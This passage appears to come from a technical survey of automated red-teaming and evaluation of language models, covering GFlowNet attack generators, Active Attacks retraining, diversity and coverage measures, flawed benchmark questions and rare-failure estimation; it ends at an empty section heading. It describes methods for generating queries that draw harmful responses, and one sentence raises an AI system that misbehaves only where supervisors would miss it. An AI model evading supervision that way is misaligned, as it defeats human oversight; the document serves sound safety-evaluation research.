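*DiveR-CT* points out a "chicken and egg" problem with this approach. A GFlowNet can learn to repeat a rare successful query in the right proportion only after it has been found, and matching probabilities to rewards does not itself encourage the search for new ones.

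### A Teacher that looks for what the Student misses

*Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* addresses this problem by training a second GFlowNet to explore. Kim and colleagues call the main model the Student and the explorer the Teacher. The Student's loss measures how far its sampling is from the right proportions, so in red-teaming the Student would be the query generator, not the chatbot being tested. The Teacher would help it find queries it generates too rarely.

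For text, which has only one order of writing, the Student's error on item x is

$$\delta(x) = \log R(x) - \log\big(Z\,g(x)\big).$$

It is positive when the Student produces x too rarely and negative when it produces x too often. For items that can be built in several ways, such as molecules, an extra term accounts for the order of the steps. The Student minimises δ², while the Teacher samples in proportion to a reward of its own:

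$$\log R_T(x) = \log\!\Big(\epsilon + \big(1 + C\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(x)>0]\big)\,\delta(x)^2\Big) + \alpha\log R(x).$$

The indicator 1[δ > 0] is 1 when the Student undersamples x and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. With C = 19, undersampled items get 20 times the weight of others. If the Student produces one item about 7.4 times too rarely and another 7.4 times too often, δ is +2 for the first and −2 for the second, so their weighted squared errors are 80 and 4. The last term uses the Student's reward R(x) to steer the Teacher towards items with high reward, and α sets its strength.

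In each round, the program takes a batch of items from the Student, the Teacher or a store of earlier items, calculates both rewards and updates both models. As the Student learns to produce an item in the right proportion, δ shrinks and the Teacher's reward for that item falls. Kim and colleagues proved that if both losses reach zero, the Student samples in proportion to R and the Teacher in proportion to R^α. Until then, the Teacher's reward keeps changing, so an optional local search helps the Teacher keep up. The search undoes part of an item, rebuilds it and keeps the new version if its reward is higher.

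A simpler alternative is to replay stored items on which the Student's loss was high. But replay can only reuse items that some model has already found, while the Teacher may generalise from patterns in the Student's losses to new items.

The main experiments did not involve language models. In one, an agent moved through a grid whose best regions lay behind areas with almost no reward, while a less valuable region in the middle acted as a decoy. A four-dimensional version had about a million possible end points, of which 1,296 gave the highest reward. With the same number of reward calculations, ordinary GFlowNet training found an average of 16.6 of these. Replaying high-loss items raised this to 46.6 and replaying high-reward items to 120.4, while the Teacher found 246.6. That is 15 times as many as ordinary training but only 19% of the total. On an easier two-dimensional grid, the Teacher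 found 94%, compared with 28% for ordinary training.

The Teacher also helped with sampling from mathematical distributions with many separate peaks, and with designing small molecules and DNA and RNA sequences. On the four-dimensional grid, removing the extra weight for undersampled items from the Teacher's reward (C = 0) left the count about the same, at 253.2. Setting α to 0.5 instead of 0 reduced the count to 85.6, although the same change helped with designing DNA sequences.

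An appendix includes one small red-teaming experiment with GPT-2, a model from 2019, as both the generator and the target. Adding a Teacher gave only slightly more success and variety than Lee and colleagues' method. Kim and colleagues warn that the Teacher may itself collapse in much larger search spaces, and suggest dividing the work among several Teachers.

### Retraining the target so that known failures stop paying

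Instead of sending a second model to look for neglected queries, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, remove the reward for the ones already found. They start with a GFlowNet generator and repeat three steps:

1. Train the generator against the target and store the queries that draw harmful responses.
2. Fine-tune the target to refuse all the stored queries.
3. Reset the generator to its base model and clear its training memory, so that it doesn't keep returning to old failures.

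At the end, they train a new generator to imitate the successful queries from every round.

The earlier example with query kinds A, B and C shows why this helps. At b = 0.1, kind C made up 75% of the generator's output and kind B only 4.5%. If retraining cuts the target's error rate on C from 60% to 2%, the next generator writes kind B 18% of the time. But flawed queries of kind D still earn their full reward, so their share rises too, as it does whenever the target improves.

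Yun and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They retrained a copy of each target on 1,024 queries from each method, then attacked every copy with queries from all the methods. All the reinforcement-learning methods had made the same number of calls to the target.

| Source of retraining queries | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 39.6% |
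| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.5% |
| Novelty bonus | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

Queries from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target retrained on ordinary GFlowNet queries, while ordinary GFlowNet queries succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target retrained on Active Attacks queries. These results show that Active Attacks found nearly all the weaknesses the other method found, as well as others it missed. The paper presents the difference as a gain of more than 400 times, but the two rates are not a before-and-after measurement because they come from different attackers against different targets.

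The extra fine-tuning added only 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training. Nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, resisted at least 97% of attacks after retraining on queries found against the smallest target. But the same type of classifier supplied the reward and judged these results, so harmful responses that it cannot recognise are missing from both.

Variety levelled off after five rounds. The generator may have reached most of the failures the classifier could detect, or it may have stopped producing new kinds of queries while other failures remained.

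### Why different wording may not mean different failures

All of the methods above need a way to measure variety, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate. The usual measures compare queries, but developers want to count failures.

Measures of text overlap, such as Self-BLEU, detect repeated wording but miss paraphrases. In the juggling example described earlier, a generator could write 1,000 stories with different characters and settings, all using the troublesome fraction 2/7, and score well for variety despite finding only one failure. These measures can also understate variety. "Which of these are mammals?" and "Which of these are not mammals?" share almost every word, but a target that fails only on the second may have trouble with negation.

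Embedding distance detects many paraphrases, but it depends heavily on what a query asks for, so one trick applied to 50 topics can look like 50 different tricks. *CoFiBreak* (2026) also identifies this dependence as a problem. Beutel and colleagues found that the queries from their novelty-bonus baseline looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite seemingly high diversity scores. Yun and colleagues saw queries that were far apart by embedding distance but mostly belonged to one category, such as requests for private information.

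Clustering puts queries with nearby embeddings into groups and counts the groups. This makes a large batch easier to review, but the count depends on how close two queries must be to share a group. A loose setting may merge arithmetic errors with misread tables, while a strict one may split queries that trigger the same arithmetic error into 20 groups.

Categories made by people are easier to interpret. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage as the number of threat categories reached, out of six. A method gets the top score if it finds one failure in each, even if 99% of its queries fall into the same category. Yun and colleagues' categorical distance also reflects how evenly the queries are spread. Two queries are at distance 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't, so the average is the chance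 that two randomly chosen queries belong to different categories. It is about 0.9 for an even spread over ten categories and 0.18 when 90% of queries are in one category and the rest in another. Neither measure can detect a kind of failure that has no category.

Testing whether a repair carries over from one set of queries to another comes closer to counting kinds of failure. If retraining the target on one set also stops it failing on a second set, the two probably share a cause. If the target still fails on the second set, that set contains something new, unless the retraining only taught the target to recognise particular wording. The direct comparison in *Active Attacks* measures whether repairs carry over in this way.

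### Estimating how many kinds remain unseen

The number of kinds of failure found does not give coverage, because nobody knows how many there are in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake with the capture-recapture method. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is already marked. Developers can do the same with two generators by checking what share of the kinds found by one were also found by the other.

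Suppose reviewers sort the valid failures from both generators into kinds. Generator 1 found n₁ = 40 kinds and generator 2 found n₂ = 30, with m = 20 in common. Generator 2 therefore found half of generator 1's kinds. If it is equally good at finding everything else, its 30 kinds are half of the total, which is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40\times 30}{20} = 60.$$

Together the generators found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 kinds, so about ten remain unseen and their combined coverage is about 83%. These estimates are imprecise because the counts are small. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 50 to 70 kinds in total, so between zero and about 20 could be missing.

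The calculation assumes that:

- the target stays the same while both generators search, which rules out comparing different rounds of Active Attacks;
- reviewers remove false alarms and recognise when two queries show the same kind of failure;
- one generator's finding a kind makes the other neither more nor less likely to find it.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because some failures are easier for any generator to find. Suppose the target has 100 kinds of failure, and each generator has a 90% chance of finding each of 30 easy kinds and a 10% chance of finding each of 70 hard ones. On average, each generator finds 34 kinds and they share 25, so the estimated total is 34 × 34 / 25, or about 46. Together they have found 43, so the estimate implies that only three are missing, when 57 are.

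Two generators with the same base model, training method and judge are especially likely to share blind spots. Using different models and methods makes the estimate more credible, but it is usually safer to treat it as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high. If developers reward the second generator for avoiding everything the first one found, the overlap might fall from 20 kinds to five, and the estimate would rise from 60 to 240 without any change in the target.

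## Checking that the hard queries are valid

Even when the judge makes no mistakes, an apparent failure may result from a flawed query. A valid query is clear, has a defensible correct response and tests the intended skill.

### How keeping failures concentrates flaws

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 queries in a pool (1%) are flawed, and the scoring always marks the target's answers to them as wrong. If the target gets 4% of the valid queries wrong, it fails 396 valid queries and all 100 flawed ones. If developers keep only the queries the target fails, about 20% of what they keep is flawed. A better target that gets only 1% of the valid queries wrong fails 99 of them and the same 100 flawed ones, so the flawed share rises to about 50%.

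In general, if a fraction s of the pool is flawed and the target's error rate on valid queries is e, the flawed share of the failures is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,e}.$$

| Error rate on valid queries | Real failures | Failures on flawed queries | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 4% | 396 | 100 | 20% |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

Flawed queries account for a larger share of the apparent failures when the target model is better, as do a judge's false alarms. A pool that works well for a weak model can therefore be nearly useless for a strong one. If the target's error rate is 1%, developers would need a pool with at most one flawed query in about 900 to keep flawed queries below a tenth of the failures.

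Stricter selection increases the share of flawed queries. The target fails a flawed query every time, so keeping only the queries it fails repeatedly removes some valid queries but no flawed ones. Requiring several models to fail has the same effect. If a second model also fails half of the 396 valid queries, 198 of them remain alongside the 100 flawed queries, and the flawed share rises from 20% to 34%. This may partly explain why Phang and colleagues found less human agreement on items filtered with stronger models.

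### Kinds of flaw

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | "How many days did February 2000 have?" with 28 as the recorded answer (it had 29) |
| Ambiguity | "Ann told Beth that she had won. Who had won?" |
| Missing information | "A train leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 km. When does it arrive?" |
| Unnatural text | "Of apples seven, the not-eaten being all but three, how many the eaten?" |
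| A different skill | An arithmetic question about sharing 66 oranges among two cricket teams, which requires knowing that a team has 11 players |

If the reference answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or information is missing, the target may not have made a mistake. If the text is unnatural or the question tests a different skill, the mistake is real but easy to misinterpret. For example, a target that fails the cricket question may still be good at division.

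A reference answer can also be incomplete. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit several clues. Among the answers initially marked wrong, the researchers found three correct alternatives from each of two strong models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and one from the best human solver. Strong models are more likely to find answers that the question writer overlooked, which is another reason apparent failures become less trustworthy as the target improves.

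A question's author can easily miss an ambiguity because they already have one reading in mind. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) checks for ambiguity numerically in puzzles that show the start of a sequence and ask for the rest. It uses a language model to measure the description length of each possible rule in bits, which is generally lower for simpler descriptions, and rejects a puzzle if any rival rule's length is too close to the shortest. In one puzzle, each term is the last three letters of a month's name in reverse order, followed by the month's number, so March becomes "hcr3". The shortest description was 128.3 bits and the required margin was 20.6, so a rival of 148.9 bits or less would have ruled the puzzle out. No rival was that short, but models' wrong answers still tended to follow the rival rules. One began with "une6" instead of "enu6". Because the puzzle had passed the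 check, such an answer is better evidence of a real mistake than it would be in an unchecked puzzle.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the same name, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions assembled by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. Specialists submitted questions with answers and explanations, and a program tried each question on several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check and went to human review.

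This process is much like training a generator. The makers offered $500,000 in prizes, and only questions that the models got wrong could win. Reviewers did not have to fully verify an explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. If the models got every flawed question wrong, and 3% of the attempted questions were flawed, then 16% of the 13,000 questions would have been flawed before review.

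The makers later audited two samples of 200 questions by having students from leading universities work through them in full. They used the first audit to find common faults and to remove or revise other questions with similar faults. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with the recorded answer to 15.4% of the questions. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

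An outside audit gave a higher figure for biology and chemistry. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, concluded that about 29% of the questions in these subjects had wrong or misleading answers. FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to check the answers against published literature, and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

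Phan and colleagues replied with their own review, which found expert disagreement on about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. They also argue that some answers come from hands-on research experience and are hard to confirm in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These points explain much of the gap between the two audits, but even the lower figure in Phan and colleagues' review means that nearly one in five of these questions is in dispute.

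The exam's physics questions have a similar problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning, closely reviewed 99 of them and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The researchers also dropped 11 questions while labelling the models' solutions. Some were contradictory or physically ill-posed, and three described imaginary universes too loosely to determine a unique answer.

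When the exam came out, the models used to filter its questions scored below 10%. In early 2026, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported a score of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3, and later models may well do better. If the 15.4% of disputed questions were all flawed and always marked wrong, they would account for about 17% of the failures of a model that scores 10%, 30% of Gemini 3's and 77% of those of a model that scores 80%. Under the same assumption, a model that answered every sound question correctly would score only about 85%. These figures are rough because some disputed answers are probably right and a model can sometimes give the same wrong answer as the answer key.

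### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), by contrast, built a test from questions that are easy for people. They identified 23 narrow skills from embarrassing model errors shared on social media, then wrote new "seed" questions that each test one skill. One finished question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

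A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and failing it had to look absurd for an advanced model. The last condition probably helps keep out flawed questions, because failing an ambiguous question doesn't look absurd to anyone who notices the ambiguity. 321 seeds qualified. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a seed and three variations.

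This filter concentrates flaws much less than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because a question passed if just one of 20 answers was wrong. Suppose the models get a valid question wrong 3% of the time, independently on each try. About 46% of valid questions then pass, so if 1% of questions were flawed before filtering, about 2% are flawed afterward.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that, for every seed in the test's final set, at least three of four independent people answered correctly, and their average accuracy was 90.8%. It is therefore unlikely that many seeds are unanswerable. Each variation needs the same check, because changing the wording or layout can introduce a new ambiguity.

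The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The exam's main measure is much stricter: a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families, while the weakest of the 18 passed 18.6% of families. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

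The human figure of 90.8% is for single tries, so it is not comparable with the family scores. Someone with that accuracy would get four different questions all correct only 68% of the time if the mistakes were independent.

Astra passes 92.4% of the 136 families, but it would pass only about 70% if its mistakes were spread evenly and independently. Its mistakes are therefore concentrated in about ten families. The results are close to what we would see if Astra always failed one question in each of those ten and answered everything else correctly. A real weakness, such as trouble with one especially crowded picture, could produce that pattern, but so could a wrong reference answer, so those questions are the best ones to check by hand.

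*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a public competition, open until December 15, that offers $50,000 in merchandise for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Like the prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, this rewards people for finding failures. Some entries will probably be flawed, so questions added to the exam will need the same checks.

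### An audit procedure

An audit should concentrate on the failures. In the example with a 4% error rate, 100 randomly chosen failures contain about 20 flawed queries, compared with about one in 100 queries from the whole pool. The procedure below combines the strongest features of these checks.

1. Draw a random sample of the target's failures and mix in some queries that it passed, so that reviewers can't assume every item is suspect.
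2. Have four people with the relevant knowledge answer each query without seeing the reference answer or the target's response. Let them report that a query has several good answers or none.
3. Run several strong models from other developers on the same queries. If they agree with each other but not with the reference answer, send the query to an expert.
4. Provisionally accept a query if at least three of the four people give the reference answer.
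5. For the target's failures, show a reviewer the target's response and ask whether it is also defensible. This catches correct alternatives like those in the Dutch puzzles.
6. Give every doubtful query to another expert, who sees all the answers and the reasons for them and decides whether the query is valid, repairable, invalid or contested.
7. Fix the source of the common flaws, then audit a new sample.

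The audit should use the models in step 3 only to choose which queries people look at more closely. If it discarded queries because of the models' disagreement alone, it would lose the hardest valid ones, as ReverseMath's check does.

The right agreement threshold depends on how hard the questions are. The table gives the chance that a query is accepted, assuming the four people make mistakes independently.

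| Type of query | Chance that each person gives the reference answer | Accepted if three of four agree with it | Accepted if all four agree with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and easy | 90% | 95% | 66% |
| Valid but hard for specialists | 60% | 48% | 13% |
| Ambiguous, with two equally natural readings | 50% | 31% | 6% |
| Wrong reference answer | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Requiring three of four reviewers to agree works well for easy questions like those in Humanity's First Exam. But it would reject about half of the valid specialist questions and still let through nearly a third of the evenly ambiguous queries. Requiring six of eight to agree lowers the share of ambiguous queries that get through to about 14%. Asking reviewers about other readings of the query, as in step 2, costs less than doubling the number of reviewers.

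When reviewers show low agreement on a specialist question, they should discuss it instead of rejecting it automatically. Phan and colleagues found that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. Treating any single objection as proof of a flaw would also reject valid questions. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of valid questions, three reviewers working independently will flag about 14% of them.

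Sample size depends on how precisely developers need to know the flawed share. If the true share is 20%, checking 100 failures gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, checking 200 gives about 5.5, and checking 400 gives about 4. A sample of 100 is enough to tell whether most failures are real, but too small to show that a repair has lowered the flawed share from 20% to 15%, which would take roughly 900 failures from before the repair and 900 from after. Developers who care about rare kinds of query should sample each kind separately, because a random sample may contain only one or two of them.

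Many doubtful queries are easy to repair. Developers can add the missing speed to the train question or accept both words in a puzzle, then run the target again. If they can't repair a query, they should remove it from the results of every model they are comparing and record why. They should put contested queries in a separate group and report scores with and without them. If Gemini 3 failed every disputed question in Humanity's Last Exam, for example, removing those questions would raise its score from 48.4% to about 57%.

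### When disagreement is real

When experts disagree about a query because the question is open, the flaw is in having a single reference answer. Suppose half of specialists would operate on a patient and half would wait. A reference answer of "operate" marks half the specialists wrong, along with any model that explains the case for each option. The best response may be to describe the disagreement, and a target model that confidently gives only one side has made a mistake even if its choice matches the reference answer.

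Removing contested questions would make the test cleaner but less representative. Phan and colleagues note that experts often disagree more about health and medicine than about other subjects. A test without contested questions would therefore measure little of how a model handles some of the hardest questions people ask it.

Even one person's answers to questions about opinion and personality vary. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, found that people gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time. A Qwen model did so 54% of the time and a Gemma model 99%. The goal is to match the human rate, so Gemma is too consistent by the benchmark's standard. A generator rewarded for contradictions would find almost none in Gemma's answers to these questions, so its queries would not show how poorly Gemma imitates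 people.

Reviewers sometimes disagree only because a query is ambiguous or because someone read it carelessly. Developers can check for ambiguity by rewriting the query so that it has only one reading and giving it to new reviewers. If the new reviewers agree, the wording was the problem. If they don't, the original reviewers can exchange evidence. A reviewer who had overlooked a fact will usually change their answer, while experts who know the same facts and still disagree probably have a real dispute.

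When there is real dispute about a query's answer, developers can replace the single reference answer with a rubric that accepts any well-supported position or requires the response to mention the main alternatives. If the reference answer is one-sided, a trained generator will learn to write queries about controversies, and the target model may look worst on the questions it answers most carefully.

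## Estimating ordinary error rates and comparing models

Removing false alarms and flawed queries makes each failure more trustworthy, but it doesn't turn the generator's failure rate into the target's error rate. Suppose the trained generator in the running example writes 70% kind C, 10% kind B and 20% flawed queries of kind D. The target then appears to fail

$$0.70\times 60\% + 0.10\times 10\% + 0.20\times 100\% = 63\%$$

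of the time, while ordinary users meet errors in 3.3% of their queries. A perfect audit would remove kind D, but the target would still fail 54% of the remaining queries.

The 63% shows that the target has a weakness and how often someone using this generator would trigger it. But that figure would be the same if kind C were a hundred times rarer in ordinary use. To estimate the ordinary error rate, developers have to correct for how the generator chose its queries.

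### Importance weighting

The standard correction is importance weighting, which counts each result in proportion to how much more often the query occurs in ordinary use than in the generator's output:

$$E_p[L] = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,L(x).$$

Developers multiply each query's loss by p(x)/g(x) and average the results. In the example, the weight is 0.014 (0.01/0.70) for kind C, 0.9 for kind B and zero for kind D. Kind C then contributes 0.6 percentage points and kind B contributes 0.9, for an estimated error rate of 1.5%.

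That is less than half the true rate. The formula works only if the generator has some chance of writing every kind of ordinary query that can fail. This generator never writes kind A, so the estimate leaves out the 1.8 points that kind A contributes, and running more of the generator's queries won't help. One warning sign is the average weight, which should be 1 but is 0.1 here because kind A makes up 90% of ordinary use.

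A generator that rarely writes queries of kind A is hardly better. If one in 10,000 of its queries is of kind A, each of those has a weight of 9,000. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 queries contain none of them and give an estimate of around 1.5%. Very rarely, a sample contains a failure of kind A, which adds 900 percentage points to the estimate. The estimates average out to the true error rate, but almost no single estimate is close to it.

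Drawing half the queries from ordinary use and half from the generator removes the bias. It also keeps every weight at or below 2, because each query is at least half as likely in the mixture as in ordinary use.

| Kind | Share of ordinary use | Share of generator's output | Share of mixture | Weight in mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 45% | 2 |
| B | 9% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| C | 1% | 70% | 35.5% | 0.028 |
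| D | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0 |

The average estimate is now the correct 3.3%, but it is less precise than one from ordinary queries alone. The variance per query is about 1.4 times as high, because half the queries went to kinds that account for few ordinary errors. But for the errors due to kind C, the variance is only about 1/45 as high. The table shows the 95% margins of error with 1,000 queries.

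| Quantity | True value | Ordinary queries only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 3.3% | ±1.1 points | ±1.3 points |
| Part due to kind C | 0.6% | ±0.5 points | ±0.07 points |

The generator therefore helps to measure rare failures, but not the average error rate. The best possible allocation among the kinds is Uesato and colleagues' rule, which samples in proportion to p(x)√L(x), and even that would lower the variance of the estimated average by only about 20%. More than half of the errors occur in kind A, where they are thinly spread, and no choice among the kinds makes them easier to find.

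### When the probabilities are unknown

A developer who runs the generator can calculate g(x) by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to successive tokens. p(x) is harder to obtain, because developers know it only in special cases such as Kim and colleagues' mathematics templates. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that developers can use any red-teaming method to estimate the probability of rare failures, as long as they can calculate the ratio of p(x) to g(x).

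For open conversation, developers can fit a language model to logged queries and use its probabilities as p(x), although the estimate then describes queries from that model and not from users. They can also train a classifier to distinguish ordinary queries from generated ones. If it sees equal numbers of each and gives a query a probability c(x) of being ordinary, the ratio is

$$\frac{p(x)}{g(x)} = \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

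This ratio is sensitive to small changes in c(x) near 1, since raising c(x) from 99% to 99.9% raises the weight from 99 to 999. With the half-and-half mixture, the weight is 2c(x), so the same change barely affects it. The estimate for rare kinds is still sensitive to small classifier errors. A perfect classifier would give a query of kind C a 1.4% chance of being ordinary, and a classifier that gave it 3% would more than double the estimate for kind C.

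A cruder method is to sort both sets of queries into kinds and weight the target's error rate on the generator's queries of each kind by that kind's share of the logs. This assumes that the generator's queries are no harder than ordinary queries of the same kind, which is unlikely because the generator was trained to write hard ones. If the target fails 30% of the generator's kind B queries but only 10% of ordinary ones, the estimated overall error rate is 5.1% instead of 3.3%, even if the estimates for the other kinds are correct.

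### Active testing

Developers can avoid the problem by choosing test items from a pool of ordinary queries. Each of the N items then represents an equal share of ordinary use, and the developers set the selection probabilities themselves. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use this approach when labels are expensive and only M items can be labelled. Suppose their selection method was rₘ times as likely as random selection to pick the item it picked at step m. That item's loss then gets the weight

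$$v_m = \frac{(N-M)/r_m + M - m}{N-m}.$$

With random selection, every weight is 1. Suppose the pool has 1,000 items and the budget is 100 labels. An item that was ten times as likely as average to be chosen first gets a weight of about 0.19, and one that was a tenth as likely as average gets about 9.1. The weighted average is unbiased, but the plain average of the chosen items overstates the error.

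Choosing items in proportion to their loss would be ideal, because a single label would then give the exact average loss. But the loss is unknown until an item is labelled, so a second model, the surrogate, predicts the right answer. Items on which the surrogate disagrees with the target model get a higher chance of selection. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum chance for every item, so that a bad prediction can't produce an enormous weight.

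The best surrogates made different mistakes from the target. In one test with an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, selecting test images by the classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than selecting them at random, while a random forest, a much simpler type of model, worked best as the surrogate. With full training sets and groups of neural networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on simpler image datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

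*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reduces the computation the method needs by using a surrogate that learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt and is not retrained after each label. Across four text-classification datasets and four versions of Llama 2, the method lowered the median estimation error by 32% compared with random selection. The paper also shows how to estimate the error from a single run, since in practice developers run the test only once. The 95% confidence intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time.

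In one setting, however, a 70-billion-parameter surrogate did badly at testing a 70-billion-parameter target. Of the 45 items with the highest loss, 75% had wrong labels, and removing high-loss items fixed the problem. The surrogate and the target probably agreed on the correct answers, so the mislabeled items had little chance of being selected. When one was selected, its wrong label gave it a high loss, and its low selection probability gave it a high weight. A smaller surrogate worked well in the same setting.

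Large weights also cause problems for current models that write out full answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* tests models from the GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.5 families, using a smaller model as the surrogate for a larger one. Kossen and colleagues' weighting did no better than random selection, whether the surrogate measured uncertainty about wording or about meaning. The paper attributes this to items on which the surrogate is confident but the target is not. Few of these items are selected, but the large weights on those that are dominate the estimate.

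Its alternative has the surrogate answer every question ten times and sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. It then draws randomly within each group, taking

$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

questions from group h, where N_h is the size of the group and p_h is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is at most 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's, apart from rounding. This caution limits both the damage from a poor surrogate and the possible gain. With 70 labels, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to 28%, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision.

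*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) uses easily obtained predictions both to choose the items and to compute the estimate. The general idea is to average the predicted losses over the whole pool, then use the labelled items to correct that average. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, but it is more precise when they are good, because the correction is then small and varies little.

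### Estimating very rare outputs

A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a pool of 10,000, however well developers choose queries from it. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists estimating such small probabilities as an open problem. One concern is that an AI system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where its supervisors would miss it.

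Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version of the problem in which they could check their estimates. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers and eight types of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish text. For each type, they picked 256 tokens that a model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and tried to estimate how often this happened. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random runs.

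The more successful approach was importance weighting. One version drew inputs from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T},$$

where s(x) is the model's score for the chosen token and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. This is the same form as the ideal generator under the drift penalty, with T in place of b. Because Wu and Hilton had defined p(x) themselves, they could calculate the weights. A simpler version that treated each position in the input separately worked better on the smaller models, while this one worked better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens mattered more.

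The other approach used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of searching for failures. It recorded sets of activations, split each set into two parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would produce the chosen token. The method was less accurate than importance weighting, but it can work when search can't. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that gave a particular output, but it would still be easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

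When a search finds no failures, importance weighting gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted for this with a fitted correction, but the fit requires the true probabilities, which developers wouldn't have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, copies and slightly alters the survivors, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round, so six rounds that each keep a tenth give an estimate of one in a million.

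When the scoring penalised over- and underestimates about equally, this method beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. The method of recombining activations tends to overestimate, so it could score better when underestimates were penalised much more. Developers may prefer overestimates when deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to release a model. Both studies used tiny models and single-token outputs, so neither shows that these methods work for long conversations with current models.

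Jones and colleagues tested much larger models by extrapolating from smaller samples. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output, which can be well above zero even if the first few responses are harmless. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they assume

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) = c\log n + d,$$

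and fit c and d to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. For example, if the top query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of drawing the harmful output and the top query in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, the formula predicts about 0.56% for the top query in 10,000 and 2% for the top query in 100,000.

Forecasts based on samples of 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances estimated the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, although the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. In a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of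 about 1.5.

The extrapolation assumes that the sample and the later queries come from the same source. Forecasts based on a trained generator's queries would therefore apply to longer runs of the same generator, which is useful for planning red-teaming. When Jones and colleagues used such forecasts to choose which of two models should write the queries, they picked the better one 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the results differed by a factor of more than 100. But the forecasts would not apply to ordinary users. Jones and colleagues warn that optimised search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can also miss real ones by searching in the wrong place.

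### Why hard queries make comparisons unfair

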